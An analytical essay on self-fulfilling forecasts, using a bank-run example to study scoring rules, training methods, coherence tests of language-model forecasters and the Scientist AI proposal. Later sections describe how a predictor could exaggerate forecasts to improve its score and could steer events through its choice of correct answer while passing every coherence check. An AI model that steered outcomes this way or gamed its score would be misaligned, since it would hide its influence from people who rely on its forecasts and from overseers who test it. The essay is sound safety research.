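Oesterheld and colleagues checked these limits by calculating the best report for straight-line reaction functions. For slopes up to 0.5, the worst error matched the limit. They then generated 1,000 random linear worlds with five possible outcomes, and the calculations for 948 of them finished in the time allowed. In those worlds, the distance between the best report and the probabilities it produced, combined across all five outcomes, averaged 0.100. The median was 0.076, and a quarter of the cases were above 0.138. The error correlated more strongly with the fixed point's distance from equal probabilities (0.41) than with the strength of the influence (0.31).

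These figures depend on how much influence the forecaster had in the random worlds. The paper's regression line implies that, on average, a change in the forecast moved the outcome by up to about 0.56 times as much. A straight line fitted to Naito and Shirado's experiment has a slope of roughly 0.18 and a self-consistent forecast of 0.375. If that line is the real curve, the report that scores best under the Brier rule would be 0.34, and the true share would be about 0.37. This gap of about three points would be hard to detect without many repetitions.

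Penalties for lying don't solve this problem. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studied an expert who faces audits as well as a score. The true probability before the forecast is p, and in the "drift" version of the model, the forecast moves the probability a fraction α of the way from p to the reported value. The expected audit penalty grows as the report moves further from p. Chan proved that unless p is 0, 0.5 or 1, reporting p is not even a local optimum under any strictly proper scoring rule, however heavy the penalty. Like squared error, the expected penalty is flat around p, so a small enough exaggeration raises the expert's expected score by more than it raises the expected penalty.

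A heavier penalty shrinks the distortion. If p = 0.6 and α = 0.25, the best report under the Brier loss is 0.65 without audits and 0.617 if the expected audit penalty equals the square of the misstatement.

Chan's remedy is to pay the expert a fixed amount whatever happens and rely on audits alone. The auditor then needs an independent way to detect departures from p, and Chan concedes that it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm. The remedy also rewards the wrong answer when p is not a fixed point, because the model defines honesty as reporting p, the baseline probability. In the "reversion" version of the model, confident forecasts push the probability back towards one half, as when voters stay at home because their candidate seems certain to win. With p = 0.9, an expert who reports 0.9 changes the true probability to 0.644.

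### Repairing the score

We can also reduce the error by choosing a rule that makes g(q)/g′(q) small everywhere. If g(q) = e^(Kq), the ratio is 1/K, and the error is f′(q)/K. Oesterheld and colleagues used exponential rules of this kind to prove that, for two outcomes and a known limit on the slope, we can choose any positive amount and find a proper scoring rule that keeps the error of every optimal report below it.

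Such a rule is hardly usable. K must be 135 to keep the error below one point for every curve as steep as the bank's. The rule then penalises a small misstatement near a probability of two thirds about six billion times as heavily as the same misstatement near one half. Training a model on this score would do almost nothing to make it accurate near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that under any rule with such a guarantee, the penalty for a small misstatement must vary across the range of probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

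An exponential rule also strongly favours some fixed points over others. Since e^(Kq) is always positive, G rises with q, so the highest correct forecast scores best. For the bank, the best report under K = 135 is about 0.944, which is within 0.2 points of the truth and leads to a run about 94% of the time. The mirror-image rule favours the lowest correct forecast just as strongly. In this example, making the forecaster accurate does not remove its incentive to bring about a particular outcome.

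With three or more outcomes, even the accuracy guarantee is impossible. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if the designer knows only a limit on how strongly a prediction can influence the outcome, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an error below a certain level. When the influence is weak, that level is at least proportional to the limit.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, reached a similar negative result for classical scoring rules in general. They propose instead scoring a forecast by an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and the probabilities it produced. For a yes-or-no event, two independent outcomes are enough for such an estimate. Suppose two identical banks receive the same forecast q, their depositors react separately, and the outcomes are y₁ and y₂. The expected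 value of (q − y₁)(q − y₂) is exactly (q − f(q))². This is the first term of the Brier loss without the second, so making runs more predictable does not improve the score.

Under this score, 0.059, 0.5 and 0.941 are all optimal, each with an expected loss of zero. The score removes the incentive to exaggerate and the preference for extreme answers, but it gives no guidance on which of the three to publish. It also requires two independent outcomes under the same forecast, and a particular bank faces a particular month only once.

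### Training procedures that reach correct answers

So far the forecaster has been choosing the report that scores best after taking its effects into account. Many ways of training a predictor instead hold the outcomes fixed while adjusting the forecast, and then collect the new outcomes. If such a procedure settles, it settles at a fixed point.

The simplest training method is repeated retraining, the correction process from the earlier examples, in which each new forecast is the frequency that the last one produced. In the bank example, a forecaster who starts at 0.51 reaches 0.80 after 12 rounds and 0.940 after 18. A forecaster who starts at 0.49 reaches 0.060 after 18 rounds.

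A natural starting value for retraining is the frequency of runs before anyone published forecasts. If that frequency is 0.30, retraining leads to a forecast of 0.059. If the records came from a more nervous period and the frequency was 0.55, the same procedure would lead to 0.941. Here, whatever set the starting value also determines which self-consistent forecast retraining reaches.

Gradient training makes smaller corrections, moving the forecast slightly after each outcome in the direction that would have reduced the loss on that outcome. Under the Brier loss, the average correction is proportional to f(q) − q, which is zero only at a fixed point. The calculation treats the outcome as given, although the forecast influenced it. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, call this a *stop-gradient*, after the programming instruction that makes a learning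 algorithm treat part of a formula as a constant.

In the bank example, small steps lead to the same forecasts as full retraining. A forecast that starts at 0.51 rises, and one that starts at 0.49 falls. Small steps do better in the traffic example, where full retraining swung between 0.059 and 0.941. A forecaster who moves only a fifth of the way to the new frequency each time settles on 0.5, because each step multiplies a small error by about 0.53.

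Reinforcement learning on the same score leads to a different forecast. A policy-gradient method tries various forecasts and makes those that score well more frequent. Each score depends on the outcome the forecast caused, so the forecast's effect on the bank counts towards its score. Reports near 0.986 score better on average than reports near 0.941, and training moves towards them. A system that learns the expected score of every possible report and picks the report with the best score also ends up at the performative optimum. Two developers could therefore use the same bank, the same Brier loss and the same starting value of 0.51, and one would get a correct forecast of 0.941 while the other got a false one of 0.986.

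This difference arises only if outcomes in training respond to the forecasts. When the questions are about the past, the system's answers can't affect the outcomes, and both methods reward reporting the true probability. Treutlein and Hudson suggest that a system trained on such data might never learn to steer outcomes, since steering would never have been rewarded. They model how it might respond to a performative question as a game between two parts of the system. One part chooses a report to match the system's beliefs, and the other updates the beliefs to reflect the report's effect. If neither part accounts for the other's response, the process can settle only at a fixed point. If the reporting part moves first and accounts for how the beliefs will change, the result is the performative optimum. Training on the past doesn't determine which of these a system will learn, and a trained system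 may pursue some other objective when it is given a new kind of question.

A third approach, no-regret learning, compares a forecaster with a rival who sees each forecast before the outcome and may report a different number. Both are scored on the outcomes that the published forecast produced. When the forecast is q, the rival does best by reporting f(q), so under the Brier loss the forecaster's expected regret in each round is (q − f(q))². Oesterheld and colleagues proved, under mild technical conditions, that average regret goes to zero exactly when the average error does. Always announcing 0.986 gives a regret of 0.0013 per round. Regret is zero if the forecaster always announces 0.941 or switches between 0.059 and 0.941 at will, because it doesn't depend on which correct answer the forecaster gives.

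If regret is instead defined by scoring the rival on the outcomes its own report would have caused, a forecaster who always announces 0.941 has a regret of 0.0063 per round, and only performatively optimal forecasts have zero regret.

Prediction markets dilute the incentive to exaggerate. In the model by Oesterheld and colleagues, each trader submits a forecast, the market publishes an average weighted by the traders' capital, and the event responds to that average. A trader who supplies a share w of the capital has only that share of the influence, and the limit on the trader's error shrinks in proportion. With equal traders and the Brier loss, the bank has these high equilibria:

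| Number of traders | Market forecast | Probability of a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.986 | 0.949 |
| 10 | 0.955 | 0.945 |
| 100 | 0.943 | 0.941 |

The market also has a matching set of low equilibria, and a small trader can't move it from one set to the other. Which set it reaches depends on what traders expect of each other, as it did among Diamond and Dybvig's depositors. If there is a single large trader, the market forecast may again be wrong, even though the small traders' own forecasts are accurate.

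### How selection by score can return

Treutlein and Hudson consider predictors trained with a stop-gradient safer than ones that maximise their score, because the former report their true beliefs and don't optimise the choice of fixed point. That choice depends instead on the starting value and the details of the procedure. It is unplanned but can still be harmful, and a developer who controls the starting value can also control the answer. Treutlein and Hudson add that a predictor with no influence on what it predicts would be safer still.

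A second layer of training can also reward forecasters for influencing outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues make this point, citing *Hidden incentives for auto-induced distributional shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), which concerns learners that change the data they will later face. Suppose a developer trains many forecasters by gradient steps that ignore the forecast's own effect, then compares their accumulated scores on live questions and keeps the best. The gradient steps don't reward influence, but the comparison does, because each forecaster's total includes scores on outcomes it helped to cause. This selection therefore favours learning methods that exploit their influence.

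For the bank, a forecaster that exaggerates and ends at 0.986 instead of 0.941 would win a comparison of expected loss. If the candidates differ only in their starting values, the comparison selects among fixed points. Suppose the correct forecasts for another bank are 0.05, 0.4 and 0.8. Forecasters that settle at 0.05 have an expected loss of 0.0475, compared with 0.16 for those that settle at 0.8, so the developer keeps the ones that settle at 0.05. If the stable answers are instead 0.2 and 0.95, the expected losses are 0.16 and 0.0475, and the developer keeps the forecasters whose announcements cause runs.

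## What coherence tests show when the answer has effects

A predictor can't be scored until the outcome is known, which is often too late for someone who has to decide now whether to trust it. Coherence tests can find errors without waiting for the outcome. If a predictor assigns a probability of 0.6 to a run and 0.6 to no run, a tester knows immediately that at least one figure is wrong. But when the predictor's answer affects the event, a coherence test can't distinguish between self-consistent answers, and a predictor that has made no mistake may fail it.

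### Every self-consistent answer passes

Let P_q(A) be the probability the predictor gives to an event A under do(q), meaning that the forecaster releases the number q. For any single q, a good predictor's beliefs form an ordinary probability distribution, so they are coherent.

Suppose the bank may have made bad loans last year, the predictor puts the probability of this at 0.2, and bad loans make a run more likely. With illustrative figures, its beliefs under four possible announcements could be these:

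| Released answer q | Bad loans | Run, if loans are bad | Run, if loans are sound | Run | Bad loans, if there is a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.059 | 0.2 | 0.175 | 0.03 | 0.059 | 0.593 |
| 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.244 | 0.410 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.280 |
| 0.941 | 0.2 | 0.985 | 0.93 | 0.941 | 0.209 |

Every row passes every test. In the last row, for example, Bayes' rule requires 0.2 × 0.985 to equal 0.941 × 0.209, and both products are 0.197.

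The row for 0.30 also passes, although 0.30 is wrong once released. To find that error, a tester has to compare the released answer with the probability of a run in the same row. The two must be equal, a requirement that Bengio and colleagues call the "performative prediction consistency constraint". This is the fixed-point condition, so it rules out 0.30 and leaves 0.059, 0.5 and 0.941.

No further coherence test can narrow these down. Tests on do(q) questions compare probabilities under one stated announcement and do not include the number the scaffold would release, so two systems with the same beliefs but different selection rules give the same replies and get the same results. Testing the released answers does not help either, because a system at a fixed point releases numbers that agree with its own row, and each row is coherent.

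One requirement does connect the rows, which is that do(q) must leave beliefs about the past unchanged. A tester can therefore check that the probability of bad loans is the same in every row. But every fixed point satisfies this requirement, so it gives no reason to prefer one of them. It also puts no restriction on the reaction function f. Given any f and any probabilities for past events, we can set the probability of a run to f(q) whatever happened in the past, and the resulting distributions are coherent for every q and agree about the past.

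The predictor may also have beliefs about which number the scaffold will release. Its overall probability of a run must then be the average of its probabilities given each possible release, weighted by how likely it thinks each release is. For example, an overall probability of 0.941 is coherent if the predictor is sure the scaffold will release 0.941, 0.059 is coherent if it is sure of 0.059, and 0.5 is coherent if it thinks the scaffold will toss a coin to choose between the two.

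### Correct answers that fail the test

Testers usually ask related questions separately. Suppose a tester asks "Will there be a run?" in one session and "Will there be no run?" in another, and each time the predictor assumes that the public will see only that answer. Suppose also that depositors react to a probability s of "no run" as they would to a probability 1 − s of a run. Because the bank's curve is symmetric, the correct answers to the second question are again 0.059, 0.5 and 0.941.

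A predictor that always reports the lowest correct answer gives 0.059 whether it is asked for the probability of a run or of no run. If it releases 0.059 for a run, depositors stay calm and the probability of a run is 0.059. If it releases 0.059 for no run, depositors conclude that a run is almost certain and panic, so the probability of no run is 0.059. Each answer is correct if released alone, but the two sum to 0.118 instead of 1.

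The traditional argument against incoherence is the Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. At these prices, somebody could spend 11.8 cents on two tickets, one that pays $1 if there is a run and one that pays $1 if there isn't, and be certain of collecting a dollar. But if the predictor releases only one answer, nobody can buy both tickets at these prices, because one price is available only if depositors are calm and the other only if they panic.

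Under the same assumption about how depositors read the two questions, an accurate predictor can fail the negation test only if the question has several correct answers. If it has just one, p, the only correct answer to the opposite question is 1 − p. An accurate predictor can fail the addition test even when every question has a single correct answer. Suppose that if the forecast probability of a run in the first half of the month is a, the actual probability becomes 0.1 + 0.5a, and that the same holds for the second half. The correct forecast for each half is then 0.2. A forecast of c for the whole month attracts more attention and makes the probability 0.2 + 0.6c, so the correct forecast is 0.5. If the bank can have at most one run, addition requires the forecast for the month to be 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

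The remedy is to treat all the answers that people will see as one joint announcement. For the two questions about the bank, this is a pair (r, s), with r for "run" and s for "no run". The pair is self-consistent if

r = P(run | do(r, s)) and s = P(no run | do(r, s)).

Both probabilities now come from the same distribution, so r + s = 1. The pair (0.059, 0.059) is not self-consistent, because the true probabilities will add to 1 no matter how depositors respond to the contradictory announcement, and at least one of the figures will be wrong. If depositors respond to a coherent pair as they would to its first number alone, the self-consistent pairs are (0.059, 0.941), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.941, 0.059).

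The same reasoning applies to any number of questions. A self-consistent joint announcement is a list of probabilities from a single distribution, so it must pass every coherence test. If the predictor knows which answers will appear together, a failed test again proves that there is an error.

### A biased choice that passes

Announcing the probabilities jointly removes the false alarms, but coherence tests can still miss a difference in the forecasts' effects. Suppose one system always releases 0.059 for "run" and 0.941 for "no run", while another always releases 0.941 and 0.059. Both pass the tests of negation, addition and Bayes' rule perfectly, although the first system's forecasts keep most banks safe and the second's cause most to fail.

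The second system passes even if the tester asks the questions separately, but the system that reports the lowest correct number fails. Its rule ignores which event the number refers to, so the outcome depends on the wording of the question. To pass, a selection rule must lead to the same outcome under both wordings. A rule can do this by always favouring runs, always favouring calm, or choosing the correct answer nearest to one half. A system that steers events towards a particular outcome can therefore do better on the test than one whose rule ignores outcomes.

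Asking about combinations of events doesn't expose the bias either. Suppose a system releases a forecast of 0.059 for each of fifty banks in one group and 0.941 for each of their fifty competitors. If each bank's depositors react only to their own bank's forecast and the runs are otherwise independent, the probability that two particular banks both suffer a run is the product of their forecasts. A system that reports these products passes every test of conjunction, even though about three banks in the group suffer runs, compared with about forty-seven of their competitors. Detecting the bias would require testing how the system selects among self-consistent forecasts.

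### Consistency checks on language models

Researchers developed coherence tests for language models because forecasts about distant events are otherwise hard to grade. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) put 380 forecasting questions, in 1,220 variants, to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. In one pair of questions, they asked whether more than half of the US Senate would be women in 2035, and whether half or less would be. They also paraphrased some questions in several ways, asked for quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the number of people who will have climbed Mount Everest by successive years, and tested whether the models' answers followed Bayes' rule.

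Each check had a measure of violation between 0 and 1. For negation, this was the distance between the answer to one question and 1 minus the answer to its opposite. Fluri and colleagues counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2, with these results:

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Order over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
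| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Fluri and colleagues asked the models the same question four times in identical words and found that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations. They also instructed the models to work out the opposite question first and then answer both together, which resembles a joint announcement. With this instruction, GPT-4's strong negation violations fell to 2.9%, but its paraphrase violations rose to 17.3%.

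In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended the method to ten checks. They took questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated others from news articles. A program combined these questions into logically related sets, and the model answered each question in a set separately.

To put all ten checks on one scale, they treated the answers as prices and calculated the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them. For a question and its negation, with answers p and s, this profit is

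−2 ln(√(p(1 − s)) + √((1 − p)s)).

Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 score about 0.01, the threshold Paleka and colleagues chose for failure. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from the forecasting sites and 52% on questions from the news. It failed 56% and 53% of the paraphrase checks, respectively. The bank forecaster's two correct answers, 0.059 and 0.059, score 1.50, about 150 times the threshold. The pair 0.941 and 0.059, from the system that always chooses a run, scores exactly zero.

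Paleka and colleagues found that models with fewer violations tended to forecast more accurately, but this depended on the check. For the law of conditional probability, violations correlated with Brier loss at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions from the news. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 on the forecasting-site questions and −0.36 on the news questions. They caution that they tested only a limited range of forecasters, and that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

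When they adjusted GPT-4o-mini's answers to remove the guaranteed profit on a particular check, its violations on that check fell, but its accuracy and its results on other checks didn't reliably improve. They also point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes several checks, including negation and paraphrase. That forecaster would even be correct in the bank example.

These failure rates are for models from 2023 and 2024 and don't show how often current systems fail. A trusted forecaster could affect some of the events, such as elections, by publishing its answers, but in both studies only the researchers received them. The questions with known outcomes that o1-mini answered had all resolved before OpenAI released the model in September 2024, so its answers couldn't have affected those outcomes. The violations were therefore real errors, unlike the false alarms that the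 bank forecaster would set off.

For the same reason, the link between consistency and accuracy may not hold for performative questions. Three systems that always release probabilities of 0.059, 0.5 and 0.941 for a run, and the remaining probability for no run, are equally consistent, but the one that releases 0.5 has a much higher expected Brier loss than the other two. Paleka and colleagues suggest that developers could train models to reduce violations, but warn that a model might learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting better. If the training included performative questions asked separately, it would penalise the "lowest number" rule but would not penalise a consistent preference for either outcome.

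### Private tests and public answers

Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their current method doesn't suit performative predictions, because it questions several copies of a model in parallel. They add that their checks don't account for multiple fixed points.

In a laboratory, only the tester reads the answer. If no depositor hears it, the correct probability of a run is the baseline, 0.30, and the correct probability of no run is 0.70. A predictor that gives these answers passes the negation test, and later events will confirm them. When the same system answers in public, three other answers are correct, and the laboratory result does not show which of them it will give. Heitzig describes the reverse problem with asking a predictor what would happen if nobody learned its answer. Once somebody reads the reply, the premise is false, and the reply no longer describes the actual situation.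 In a private test the premise is true, but it becomes false when the system goes into use.

The predictor may not know whether a question is a private test or whether the public will see its answer. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance of the first and an 80% chance of the second. The only self-consistent answer is then 0.137, as in the earlier example of a forecast that might go unnoticed. But the true probability of a run is 0.30 if the question was a test and 0.096 if the forecast was published, so 0.137 is correct only as a weighted average of the two. The predictor will also give 0.863 for no run and pass the negation test, so the tester won't learn from the result that three different answers would each be correct if published.

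Testing can affect the event. Fluri and colleagues observe that people won't follow a model's recommendation if a check reveals a problem with it. If a failed test keeps the bank forecast from the public, the probability of a run returns to the baseline. An accurate predictor would have to account for this, so its answer would depend on whether it predicted that it would pass the test.

The tester has to specify who will read the answer, which other answers they will see and in what order, and what will happen if the system abstains or fails. Otherwise, a test of a performative question is not well defined. The tester also has to give the predictor this information, since without it the predictor may forecast a different event from the one the tester means.

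Alternatively, the tester can put the announcement into the question: "If the published forecast is 0.941 and no other forecast appears, how likely is a run?" This question has a definite answer even in a laboratory, as long as the reply stays there. The tester can ask it together with related questions to check each row of the table and confirm that beliefs about last year's loans stay the same. Repeating it for many values of q traces the curve f and shows where the fixed points are, but not which of them the system would release.

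### Whether coherence is required at all

So far, coherence has been a minimum requirement for correct joint announcements. The philosopher Michael Caie argues in "Rational Probabilistic Incoherence" (2013) that a rational person should sometimes violate it. Campbell-Moore sets out Caie's argument and replies to it in *Self-Referential Probability* (2016).

One of her examples, adapted from Greaves, concerns Alice, who hopes for a promotion. Her insecure boss will promote her only if she lacks confidence, and she can't feign that. She will get the promotion if and only if her credence, or degree of belief, that she will get it is below 0.5. So f, the probability of promotion given her credence, is 1 for credences below 0.5 and 0 from 0.5 upwards. This jump leaves f with no fixed point, so whatever credence Alice adopts won't match the resulting probability.

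Caie proposes judging credences only by how accurate they would be in the world that would result from having them. Suppose we grade Alice by her average Brier loss on "promotion" and "no promotion". The best coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5, with a loss of 0.25. If she has a credence of 0.5 in promotion and 1 in no promotion, she won't be promoted. Her credence in no promotion is then exactly right, and her loss is 0.125. No other pair has a lower loss, even though these credences add up to 1.5.

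Caie's second argument is based on self-knowledge. If Alice knows that her credence that she will be promoted is below one half, she can infer that she will be promoted and should be certain of it. If she knows that it is one half or more, she should be certain that she won't be promoted. So if her credences are coherent, she can't know what they are.

*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* rejects the view that the puzzle is just a trick of self-reference. Campbell-Moore explains in her thesis that a language without self-referential sentences could not describe many ordinary situations, including Alice's.

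Her own objection is that Caie's criterion has consequences that are harder to accept than the puzzle. For a sentence that is true exactly if the agent's credence in it is at most one half, the criterion recommends a credence of one half. That credence makes the sentence true, so an agent who follows the recommendation is unsure of a fact about her own credence. The criterion can also require different credences in logically equivalent sentences. If credences can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, it can even require a credence of −1/4 in a sentence that is true exactly if the agent's credence in it lies between −1/4 and 1/2.

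The recommendation also depends on how we measure inaccuracy. Campbell-Moore constructs a sentence that is true if the agent's credence in it is at most 0.5, or if that credence is at most 0.6 and the credence in its negation is at least 0.2. The best credences in the sentence and its negation are 0.5 and 0 under absolute error, but 0.6 and 0.2 under the Brier loss.

The main question is whether adopting a belief is an act that we should judge by its consequences. Caie treats it as one, and the same approach moved the score-maximising bank forecaster from 0.941 to 0.986. This approach can produce incoherent answers even when correct and coherent ones exist. Suppose the forecaster publishes figures for both "run" and "no run", the Brier rule grades both, and depositors read only the first. The forecaster then minimises its total loss by announcing about 0.992 for a run and 0.050 for no run,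 or the mirror image of this pair. The first pair adds up to 1.042 instead of 1 because exaggerating the figure that depositors read makes the outcome more predictable, and exaggerating the other has no such benefit. A negation test would catch this forecaster, so coherence tests can sometimes detect a system that exaggerates to improve its score.

Campbell-Moore rejects Caie's criterion and suggests that an agent should use her current credences to assess possible ones. On Dutch books, she concludes that agents in such cases shouldn't bet according to their credences. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues instead that an agent should suspend judgment when a credence is itself evidence about the proposition. But suspending judgment also has effects. If Alice has no credence in her promotion, she doesn't have a credence of one half or more, so her boss promotes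 her.

A predictor inside a scaffold can avoid Caie's dilemma because its estimates are separate from its released answer. A colleague who keeps her opinions to herself can be certain that Alice will be promoted if Alice's credence in her own promotion is 0.4 and won't be if it is 0.6, and still have coherent beliefs. In the same way, a predictor can have coherent estimates for every do(q) even when no q would be correct. This works only while the estimates stay private. If depositors could read them and reacted to them, the estimates would influence the run just as Alice's confidence influences her promotion.

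## Whether a hidden objective can act through the choice of answer

Coherence tests can't distinguish a system that always announces 0.941 from one that always announces 0.059, because both systems' answers obey the laws of probability. The difference would matter most if a hidden objective made the choice. The argument that an objective could do this without a single false forecast has four premises:

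1. The question has several fixed points.
2. The predictor can foresee people's reactions to each possible answer well enough to find the fixed points.
3. The predictor, and not an outside rule, determines which fixed point people see.
4. The predictor's pick follows a preference about the event or its consequences.

If all four are true, the preference affects the event although every released answer is correct.

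Each premise can fail. If the reaction function is too flat, only one answer is correct, so the predictor has no choice to make. A predictor that can't foresee reactions may still reach a fixed point by repeated correction, but the starting value then determines which one. If a published rule in the scaffold picks the answer, the predictor's preferences don't affect the choice. And a predictor that does choose may do so without regard to the outcome, for example by reporting the first answer its search finds.

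### What the preference costs

In the bank example, announcing 0.941 instead of 0.059 raises the chance of a run from 5.9% to 94.1%. Both answers have an expected Brier loss of 0.0556, and both are calibrated and coherent. The predictor can therefore act on a preference for either outcome without doing worse on any of these measures.

When a forecast does not affect the event, misstating the probability increases the expected loss and can be detected from the record. Suppose the probability that a river will flood is 0.30 whatever anyone announces, and a predictor with a preference for evacuation announces 0.40. Its expected Brier loss rises from 0.21 to 0.22, an increase equal to the square of the 0.10 misstatement. After about 84 such forecasts, the gap between the announced 40% and the observed 30% would typically reach two standard errors. No number of observations would reveal an error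 in the forecast of 0.941, because the event has that probability once the forecast is announced.

Feedback alone doesn't let a forecaster act on a preference without increasing its expected loss. The coin whose bias responds weakly to the forecast has only one correct forecast, 0.643. To lower the probability of heads by ten percentage points, to 0.543, a forecaster would have to announce 0.31. This 23-point error raises the expected loss from 0.230 to 0.303.

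A price also returns if the fixed points have different scores. Suppose the stable fixed points are 0.05 and 0.8 for one bank, and 0.2 and 0.95 for another. Three selection rules would then give these results:

| Selection rule | First bank | Second bank | Average expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour low uncertainty | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| Favour calm | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.104 |
| Favour runs | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.104 |

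At the first bank, favouring a run adds 0.1125 to the expected loss and raises the probability of a run by 75 percentage points. Misstating the probability of a flood by 75 points would add 0.5625, five times as much, and would not change the actual probability of a flood.

The forecast of 0.8 at the first bank is calibrated despite its higher loss, because runs follow 80% of such announcements. An observer would have to know that the predictor could also have announced 0.05 to see that a lower loss was possible. The loss affects the predictor's choice only if somebody scores its live forecasts and uses the scores to train or select it. Such training or selection would favour forecasts with low uncertainty, whether or not a run is the likely outcome.

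### A withdrawn argument for concern

The essay *Predictors as Agents* argued that pure prediction could produce such pressure by itself. In its example, a model watches an AI laboratory through a camera and learns to predict what the camera will record. Researchers consult the model before they hire somebody or choose a project, so its predictions influence later recordings. A powerful enough model would learn this and look for predictions that remain true after people read them. Since some futures are easier to predict than others, these fixed points would have different scores, and the model would output the best-scoring one.

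In the essay's example, two coworkers, Alice and Bob, suspect each other of plotting. If the model predicts that Alice will denounce Bob, he spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him on an important issue, he tries to make peace and she supports him. The model would choose whichever outcome was easier to predict. In an extreme case, it might find a speech that made listeners repeat it and then behave very predictably, for instance by killing themselves. The essay leaves open whether such a speech exists.

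The essay's author has since withdrawn the argument. Suppose the model assigns 70% probability to one self-fulfilling story, A, and 30% to another, B, and the world follows whichever story the model outputs. The data then contain A 70% of the time, as the model already predicts. Training improves the model's account of each story but doesn't make B more common, even if B is easier to predict in detail.

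A calculation for the logarithmic score supports this. Let w be the probability the model gives to A. Training pushes w up in proportion to 1/w when A happens, and down in proportion to 1/(1 − w) when B happens. Any value of w makes itself correct, as in Greaves's Leap, so A happens with probability w. The average push is therefore w × 1/w − (1 − w) × 1/(1 − w), which is zero. The details of each story add a term to the score that doesn't depend on w.

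The withdrawn argument still applies if a developer uses the score as a reward for the story the model outputs, or compares finished systems by their live scores, as Krueger and colleagues warned. Without such rewards, the author now expects the model's learning bias to determine the mixture, giving simpler fixed points more weight. This could still lead to strange outcomes, but the system would not be searching for them.

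Heitzig states the concern without relying on scores. Whichever of the three self-fulfilling forecasts the system gives the startup founder, it has made a decision about her future for reasons that didn't come from her question. He calls this discretion, and argues that a capable system could use it to steer towards outcomes it favours. His argument, like the similar worry in the original Scientist AI proposal, shows that a system with a preference could act on it through its choice of forecast, but not that any trained system has such a preference.

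### When choosing an answer amounts to intending the outcome

The philosopher David Velleman studied a similar freedom in people in his 1989 paper "Epistemic Freedom". Holton explains in his lecture notes *Free Will XV* that Velleman regards an intention as a belief that one will do something because of that very belief. Someone who could take either the train or the car can correctly say "I will take the train" or "I will drive". The statements contradict each other, but whichever one the person says will be true. A forecaster who can correctly announce either 0.059 or 0.941 is in the same position.

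According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Velleman on Intention*, Velleman counts a self-fulfilling belief as an intention only if it is "motivated by a desire for [its] fulfillment" and represents itself that way. To show why the desire is needed, the notes describe an insomniac who believes that he won't fall asleep. The belief may keep him awake, but he doesn't intend to stay awake.

By this standard, a forecaster who announces 0.941 because the training records came from a nervous year resembles the insomniac. A good forecaster knows that the forecast causes runs, but this one did not choose it out of a desire for runs. If the forecaster would have announced 0.059 had that number caused runs instead, the choice looks much more intentional.

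The rule that favours low uncertainty can be a mechanical habit in this sense. It leads to a run at the second bank in the table and prevents one at the first, because it depends on how far the probability is from one half, not on what happens to depositors. The same behaviour could come from a preference for a predictable world. A system with that preference would have a reason to make events more predictable in other ways, such as exaggerating when there is only one correct answer, while a system with only a habit of choosing the most certain correct answer would not.

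The depositors' losses are the same whichever explanation is right, but the explanation matters for predicting what the system will do in new situations. A system with a habit will keep choosing answers by the same feature of the numbers, whereas one with a preference may find other ways to bring about the same outcome.

It matters less whether the predictor is free in any deeper sense. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* criticises accounts that base this freedom on a lack of constraint, as when the evidence fits several beliefs because each would come true if held. It considers accounts based on ignorance more promising. On these accounts, people seem free while deliberating partly because their evidence leaves open how they will decide. A predictor that knew its own selection rule perfectly would lack this ignorance, but it would still have three correct answers to the question about the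 bank, and its rule could still reflect a preference for one outcome.

### Training that never rewards consequences

Bengio and colleagues reply that a preference needs a source, and that their training provides none because consequence-invariance rules out any training signal that depends on the effects of the predictor's answers. The same rule applies when choosing which saved version of the network to keep. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its answers. If people later observe those effects, the observations may enter the dataset for a later training run as ordinary records.

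This removes the pressure that the withdrawn essay described, and also the selection of finished systems by their live scores. It doesn't apply to today's assistants when people use them as forecasters. Developers train these assistants on human text and then reward responses that evaluators approve of. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that imitating human text passes on human drives, and they would not start their predictor from an existing language model.

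However, a network may have a preference that training never rewarded. When the objective leaves a choice open, the network's starting weights and learning biases determine what it does. An objective that favors no particular outcome would not create a preference for runs, but it also would not correct one that arose by accident and caused no errors.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance formally, as a symmetry. Imagine a reshuffling σ of all possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior, so that every event becomes an event of the same prior probability. Write σx and σy for what the statements x and y become. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if

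Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every such reshuffling and every question it can receive. A training process is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its reshuffled version alike, so that each possible update of one is as likely as the corresponding update of the other. The requirement applies to training and not to the predictor itself, because a randomly initialised network would almost certainly violate the symmetry.

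The posterior is consequence-invariant, but an objective that rewards particular outcomes is not. Suppose two equally accurate predictors tend to bring about different but equally probable events, E and E′, and the objective scores the first predictor higher because it rewards E. If a reshuffling swaps the two events, an objective that still rewards E must now score the second predictor higher. A consequence-invariant objective would give each predictor the same score as before, so it can't favor a predictor for bringing about E.

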